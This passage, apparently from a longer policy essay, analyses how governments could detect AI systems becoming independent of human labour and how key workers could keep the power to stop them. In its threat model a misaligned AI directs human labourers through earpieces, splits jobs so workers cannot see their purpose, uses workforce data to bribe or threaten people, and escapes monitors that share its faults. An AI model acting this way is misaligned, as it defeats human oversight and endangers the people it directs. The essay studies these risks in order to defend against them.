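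Monitors also need to know whether AIs are directing human workers, because AI-directed labor can spread without any new robots. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, comes closest to covering this. It classes AI systems that help build robots, chips or chipmaking equipment as high risk, and would require their data centers to keep records of what the systems did. Guards would carry the records to research sites, where safety researchers could study them. If an AI directed human builders, the records should include its instructions.

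Auditors could also pick 200 work orders a month from a power company and trace each one to find out who decided the job was necessary, who could have canceled it, and whether that person understood it. If managers approved every AI-written order within seconds and never changed one, they would not really be supervising the work.

| Tool | What it could show | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
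|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | New factories, power plants and data centers | Who or what does the work inside | In use |
| Robot counts | How fast each type is multiplying | What the robots can do | Rough estimates; a compulsory register is only a proposal |
| Chip register | Where AI hardware is and how fast it grows | Chips hidden before the register began | Export controls cover part of this; a full register is only a proposal |
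| International inspections | What is inside data centers and chip factories | Sites nobody suspects | Practical now, but no agreement gives inspectors access |
| Records of AI systems that build robots and chips | What the AI did and whom it directed | AI running outside the scheme | Proposal |
| Count of the minimum human workforce | How many people AI still needs | Skills that machines have but do not yet use | Proposal |

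The United States is still discussing basic monitoring measures. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the government arrange to build one fully verifiable data center, fund research on verification, and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without those countries' help.

### How much warning governments would get

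Suppose monitors raise the alarm when the world has 8 million capable robots. The number is doubling every year, and governments take two years to agree on a limit and enforce it. By then there are 32 million robots, four times as many. In general, if the number doubles every *D* years and the response takes *L* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*):

| Robots double every | Growth during a 1-year response | 2-year response | 5-year response |
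|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold |

Two years is a reasonable guess for how long one determined country would need. In the 1970s, about 23 months passed between the biologists' letter about gene splicing and the official American guidelines, even though the scientists cooperated and one agency funded most of the work. Rival countries could easily need five years.

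Slow statistics would add to the delay. If the number of robots passed the threshold just after a yearly count, the next count would be a year away, and officials might need another six months to publish it. With a two-year response after that, the number of robots would grow for three and a half years, reaching about 11 times the threshold. Quarterly counts published within three months would reduce this to less than six times.

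The middle estimate of the window assumes that AI needs 32 million robots to become self-sufficient. For a limit to take effect before that point, governments that relied on yearly robot counts would need an alarm to go off much earlier, at about 2.8 million. On that estimate's schedule, the world would pass 2.8 million in mid-2032 and reach 32 million in early 2036, about three and a half years later. Many people would probably find an alarm at 2.8 million robots premature.

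Tracking the minimum human workforce could give much less warning than tracking the number of robots. Factories have to build robots one by one, but a single software update might let a million existing robots do a job that previously needed 200,000 people. Monitors should therefore run laboratory tests of what robots can do, as well as record what companies use them for.

### Where monitoring could fail

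Ordinary automation looks much like an AI's preparation to operate without people. China-US Focus describes a Chang'an car factory in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots have helped cut production costs by 20%. Any car company would want such a factory, and so would a misaligned AI seeking independence. More unusual signs, such as a huge stock of spare parts or a private power plant, also have innocent explanations. For example, a data center owner might build a power plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

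Monitors should measure how much a plant depends on people rather than guess its owner's motives, because a plant that can run without people reduces human leverage whatever its owner intended. A real drawback is that honest companies would face restrictions for making their factories more efficient.

A warning is also useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. In 1949 the United States had its new detection network running in time for the first Soviet atomic test, but by then the American nuclear monopoly was over. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for relying on transparency without a proper procedure for deciding what to do next. In the scenario, countries ban a dangerous training practice once most of them, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. In practice the strongest countries could refuse. They could also refuse to act on a report that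 robots were multiplying too fast.

Friedman adds that Plan A expects each country to have the other's strengths. China is good at directing companies but much worse at independent auditing and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has better courts and more private expertise, but its government cannot quickly tell industry what to build. A Chinese warning might therefore never reach the public, and an American one might be accurate but lead to years of lawsuits.

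People could not check every repair record from thousands of sites, so AI systems would do most of the checking, and they might have the same fault they were looking for. Plan A proposes using independently trained AI systems to monitor one another, but this helps only if their faults differ. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous cases will get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a fault they share, just over 5% will get past both, and adding a third monitor with the same fault will hardly help.

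Better lie detectors for AI would make the monitors easier to trust, but in Plan A's scenario they become reliable only in 2037. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will work as hoped in time. Until then, people should do some of the checking themselves, for example by counting robots in a warehouse or reading an electricity meter. They can also test the monitors by hiding a few hundred unregistered robots and seeing whether anyone notices.

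Monitoring could help a misaligned AI, which could use a list of the hardest-to-fill jobs to decide whom to bribe, threaten or replace first. Governments should publish the totals and keep the names and sites secret, preferably on computers that AI systems cannot reach.

### Thresholds for action

Governments could decide in advance how to respond to each warning. Barrientos's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job* describes an OpenAI policy paper that does this for unemployment. Measures such as a four-day week at full pay would start when job losses from AI reached a set level. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would bring in new limits if production of consumer computers headed toward about twice its current level.

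A set of triggers for self-sufficiency might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real count could show that they need to be much higher or lower.

| Warning | Action |
|---|---|
| The world has 3 million capable robots | A limit on further growth takes effect |
| The minimum human workforce falls below 1 million | Counts become quarterly, and outside experts repeat them |
| The minimum human workforce falls below 100,000 | Critical sites need permission to automate any more human tasks |
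| A data center and its power supply run for 90 days without people | Inspectors test every similar site, and owners may not copy the design |
| People change or refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 AI-written work orders at a critical site | People take over planning there until auditors are satisfied |

AI companies and robot makers should not do the monitoring, because they have a financial stake in the results. National statistics agencies would be a natural choice, because they already collect confidential information from businesses. Legislatures should set the thresholds, since voters will disagree about how much economic growth to give up to keep human leverage over AI. The United States and China would eventually need to agree on the main thresholds, or companies could automate fully in whichever country had the weaker rules.

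The law could also make each action automatic unless the legislature voted to stop it. If that shortened the response from two years to three months, a robot population that doubled every year would grow by 19% instead of quadrupling before the limit took effect.

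## Keeping people in key industrial jobs

Monitoring can show how many people AI systems still need, but not whether those people could stop them. Some of the workers who supplied coal and oil in the last century forced governments to give in, while others who were just as necessary worked under guard. Keeping people in key jobs preserves human leverage only if they can refuse to work and refusing has consequences.

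### When a needed worker has power

For a refusal to matter, four things have to be true:

- No machine or other person can take over the job quickly.
- The worker knows what the work serves, and so when to refuse.
- The worker can refuse without going hungry or to prison.
- The worker can coordinate with enough others to stop the work.

The effect of a strike also depends on the plant's reserves. Suppose a plant can run for *B* days without the strikers, its owner needs *R* days to replace them, and they can hold out for *E* days. The strike then interrupts production for the smaller of *R* and *E*, minus *B*. A two-week strike by workers nobody can replace will stop a pumping station for two weeks if it has no reserves. The same strike would not interrupt production at a plant that can run for a month without maintenance.

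The table applies these conditions to three jobs. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| | Grid operator in a control room | Technician in a chip factory | Laborer who follows an AI's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace quickly? | For now | Yes | No |
| Knows what the work serves? | Yes | Partly, since chips have many uses | Often not |
| Can refuse? | Yes, though the law may limit strikes | Yes, at the risk of losing the job | Yes, but somebody else will take the job |
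| Can coordinate? | Yes | Yes within a factory, less easily between countries | Only with difficulty |
| How soon would a stoppage affect running AI systems? | Hours to days | Months to years | Depends on the task |

Grid operators can cause trouble soonest, but an AI that could run the control room would bring *R* close to zero. The crews who repair lines and substations should keep their leverage longer, so a policy that protected only control-room jobs would leave out the more important workers.

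Chip technicians are much harder to replace. But a strike that stopped only the supply of new chips would have to last for years to shut down existing AI systems, and few strikers could hold out that long without government support.

Cotra and Lee imagined laborers whom an AI directs through earpieces. A laborer like this has very little power alone. The AI supplies the expertise, so a newcomer can start almost at once. It can also divide a job so finely that nobody doing it knows its purpose, and workers who communicate through its headsets cannot easily organize in secret. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 such workers and can train a replacement in a day. If 50 refuse to work, it hires 50 others. If 900 refuse together and nobody will take their places, most of the work stops. AI systems would need these workers as a group but could do without any one of them, and widespread unemployment would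 make replacements easier to find.

### Coal, oil and strikes

In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) traces mass democracy partly to the power of coal workers. Coal traveled from a few mining regions to the cities along narrow routes, and miners, railwaymen and dockers at the junctions could cut off the supply. American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average industrial worker between 1881 and 1905. They usually worked in pairs underground, far from any manager, and decided for themselves where to cut. Strikes in 1889 shocked the German Kaiser into supporting labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat to the energy supply helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs and votes for all.

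Oil weakened that power, in Mitchell's account. Producing it takes fewer workers than producing the same energy from coal, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if a strike closes one port. After the Second World War, American planners helped Western Europe switch toward oil partly to undermine its coal miners.

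In Mitchell's examples from the Middle East, workers' power depended heavily on the conditions above. Iraqi Communists organized in the workshops that did all the country's railway repairs, where a stoppage of 10–15 days would have halted every train. In 1948, Iraqi oil workers shut down a pumping station that also supplied fuel to other stations. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. In Haifa in 1936, workers also struck at vital sites, but the British defeated the strike by replacing them with navy engineers on the trains and Jewish workers at the port and refinery.

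In *More and More and More*, the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects a central part of this story. He argues that oil could not have bypassed the miners because it did not replace coal. Making cars took a lot of coal, and electricity made coal more important. The number of miners fell because each one produced more, and the worldwide number did not peak until the 2010s. Pirani (2025) notes in a review that Fressoz sees academics' enthusiasm for Mitchell's book as evidence of a "paradoxical lack of interest in the history of production".

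This criticism weakens Mitchell's explanation of why miners lost power, but not the evidence that they once had it. It also changes the lesson for AI. Even if companies never find a way to do without chip technicians or electricians, they could reduce these workers' power just as much by giving them better machines, until a site that once needed 1,000 people needs 50.

Coal mining did not always lead to democracy, either. The historian Victor Seow has studied the huge Fushun mine in Manchuria, which Japanese, Chinese Nationalist and Communist managers ran in turn, and several historians discuss his findings in *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance* (Spiro 2024). The managers wanted to replace miners with machines, but demand for coal rose so fast that they kept needing workers. They treated the workers as interchangeable and closely policed their movements. Seow counts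 26 major strikes between 1914 and 1930, but few succeeded, and those that did lasted at most three days and needed at least 500 miners. During the Second World War the mine used forced labor. One of the historians wonders whether there was more resistance than the surviving records show. Even so, Fushun is the closest historical parallel to AI-directed labor, and its managers could not monitor every worker through a head-mounted camera, as an AI could.

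Iran offers the best evidence that a small group of workers can still stop a state. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* describes the strikes that helped overthrow the shah in 1978–79. The oil industry employed about 80,000 people, only 2.3% of Iranian workers, or roughly twice that number including subcontractors. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 quit. By early January 1979, the month before the monarchy fell, the country needed almost four times as much fuel as it was producing, and the army and the ministries were running short.

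*Reasons to Revolt*, an article on the strikers, finds that they knew they had considerable power to disrupt the country. But they joined a revolution that had already brought huge crowds into the streets. Eighty thousand technicians trying to stop a popular AI company would have a much harder time.

### What American dockworkers won

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have used a strike to limit automation. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) walked out for three days in October 2024. Its members returned to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, but the two sides still disagreed about automation. Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union in December, gCaptain reported, and the union and employers reached a deal in January.

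The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those with no human interaction, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). Employers must also consult the union much earlier when they plan to buy new technology. WSWS (2025), a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders, reports that both sides must agree before a port introduces anything new. According to an unnamed source in Fortune (2025), ports gained more freedom to modernize but must hire new workers when they do.

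The union had asked for more than this. Its president had wanted "absolute airtight" language against even partial automation, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*. The ban on full automation was already in the previous contract, according to S&P Global (2023), and the ILA says it first won the ban in 2018.

The ban also allows machines to do nearly all the work. The ILA complains that "semi-automated" cranes do 95% of their work on their own and people handle only the final placement of containers. If 100 operators once did all the work, five could now do what remains. A job guarantee might keep the other 95 employed, but the port would no longer need them.

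Still, the dockworkers got more than most groups threatened by automation. Shippers could not quickly move that much cargo elsewhere, and the workers had a union that could call them all out on strike at once. The contract expires on September 30, 2030, three months before the shortest plausible window would close. If the window lasts until 2038, the dockworkers will have to win these limits again in 2030, and perhaps again around 2036. Each time, employers may have better machines to replace them with.

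### Licenses, drills and practice

A contract can keep people employed without ensuring that they can take over from the AI. Licensed human operators at critical plants, regular drills without the AI, and enough ordinary practice to maintain skills would help preserve that ability.

Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained repairers "might be in short supply" once robots do the work. This is a prediction, but aviation provides some evidence for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When automation takes over routine work, people lose the practice that would maintain their skills, but they still have to handle emergencies, which require the most skill.

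Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing instrument failures. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people lose the ability to understand a situation before the ability to work the controls.

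In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled a flyable airplane and did not recover, and 228 people died. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Because automation has made flying much safer overall, the accident is a reason to give pilots more practice flying by hand rather than to remove autopilots.

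People with manual skills can also get an automated system working again after it fails. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Utilities restored it within hours, largely by sending crews to close circuit breakers by hand. This would have taken longer if only software could operate the breakers, or if the crews had never closed one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually, and they must keep passing tests to stay qualified. Governments could require similar licenses for people who run or repair power grids, large data centers and chip factories. A license could come with a legal duty to refuse dangerous orders and protection from dismissal for doing so. Licensing would also make these workers slower to replace, which would increase their leverage but could cause shortages if too few people qualified.

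Drills should make people find the fault as well as fix it. At the one-gigawatt data center described earlier, 250 workers might each spend five days a year running equipment without AI. That is 1,250 working days, or about five full-time jobs. At $100,000 a job, the time would cost $500,000, or 2% of the site's wages. Any lost output would add to that cost.

Skilled workers would probably lose their skills faster than they would retire. If a trade trained nobody after 2028 and its members were spread evenly across 40-year careers, only a quarter of them would have retired by 2038. But if robots did all the work from 2028, the rest might not have done a real repair for ten years. Regular practice is therefore more urgent than training many new people, at least if the window is fairly short. Over several decades, a trade with no apprentices would disappear however often its older members practiced.

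### Using job losses to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred propose using workers' anger over job losses to build support for banning research into dangerous AI. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that AI accidents could build that support, and that preventing small accidents might therefore backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that deliberately allowing accidents is hard to defend, and that a very capable misaligned AI might behave well until it was too late.

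In their plan, rapid automation puts many people out of work, and unions around the world demand a ban on advanced AI. Unions have far more members than AI safety groups and more experience organizing across borders. Companies would also find mass unemployment harder to dismiss as a technical glitch. The ban might last for decades or just long enough for alignment research to succeed.

The plan depends on job losses coming quickly. If they came slowly, some workers would find new jobs, others would blame themselves, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore say AI safety advocates might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a basic income.

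They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but argue that it is better than allowing accidents, because societies normally let companies replace workers with machines. But high unemployment could produce authoritarian governments, worsen international conflict and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan could also undermine itself, because some advocates would have to encourage automation while others organized its victims, who would be unlikely to forgive the advocates if they found out.

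Another problem is that AI might become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies must keep selling useful products to attract investment, so automation will probably come first. That reply is weaker now that companies use AI to speed up their own research. A company could go from causing modest job losses to building superintelligence in a year or two, while a global labor movement was still starting to organize.

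Office workers who lose their jobs can still vote and march, but they cannot strike. The people who could stop an AI company are the electricians, grid crews and technicians it still needs, but many of them may be earning high pay from the data center boom. The plan has a better chance if these workers act on behalf of people who have already lost their jobs. That has happened before, and Mitchell notes that strikes often spread between mines, railways and docks.

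A long ban might also hold back alignment. Unions might not distinguish research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, since both could lead to machines that take jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred hope unions would make that distinction. Safety advocates could make this more likely, without wishing for mass unemployment, by working with unions now on things both want, such as licensed operators and the right to refuse an AI's orders.

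### Rubber stamps and elevator operators

People who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found that this affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. An operator who had to approve 240 AI-written orders in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each, and after months without a mistake would probably use much less.

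Governments could limit how many orders each operator approves, and inspectors could insert faulty orders to see how many the operator catches. But even an operator who approves everything has leverage if the plant cannot run after they walk out.

Critics can point to many rules that were justified as safety measures but protected jobs. A 2025 column republished by Human Progress gives two examples. The railway and horse-carriage industries supported a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. American cities required human elevator operators for decades after automatic elevators became safer and cheaper. The column warns against doing the same to driverless cars, citing trials in which they had 70–90% fewer crashes than human drivers.

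The criticism is fair, and it suggests how to choose which jobs to protect. A rule that keeps the elevator operator employed preserves no leverage, because passengers can press the button themselves. But a data center may eventually lose power if the only crew able to replace the transformer at a neighboring substation leaves. Governments should protect jobs like the crew's and let jobs like the operator's disappear, even when the people who hold the operator's kind of job have more political influence. They should also pay to retrain the people who lose those jobs, or unions will have a strong reason to call every job critical.

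In September 1945, a strike by elevator operators kept many New Yorkers from reaching their offices for days and gave building owners another reason to install automatic elevators. American planners responded to Europe's coal miners in a similar way. Workers who strike often may therefore speed up their own replacement, which is a reason for people who maintain AI systems to refuse that work only in an emergency.

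Workers can also lose their leverage to someone else. In late December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran's revolution, set up a committee to coordinate the oil strikes. Jafari reports that by late January the committee oversaw almost the entire industry and issued export permits. The oil workers had strike committees at each site but no strong national organization of their own. After the revolution, the new authorities repressed and dissolved the workers' councils.

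Governments can withhold workers' skills without asking the workers, as the United States did when it barred toolmakers' employees from servicing Chinese chip factories. This may be enough to stop a misaligned AI, because a government can order a shutdown faster than a union can organize one. But if the AI controls the government, or its owners prefer to keep it running, the last people able to stop it would be workers with their own organization and a legal right to refuse.

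Workers could also stop the wrong things. Iran's strikes left most houses unheated in winter. A union might shut down an AI system that diagnoses cancer because it threatens radiologists' jobs, or block robots that would keep people away from live power lines. A misaligned AI might encourage a strike against the inspectors investigating it.

It would reduce this danger to give operators at critical sites a narrow right to refuse any order from an AI until a named human manager had explained its purpose and accepted responsibility for it. They would keep their ordinary right to strike over pay and jobs, with minimum service for hospitals and heating. The right to refuse would do little against a manager who was working with the AI, so operators should also be able to refer a refused order to an outside inspector before the work went ahead.
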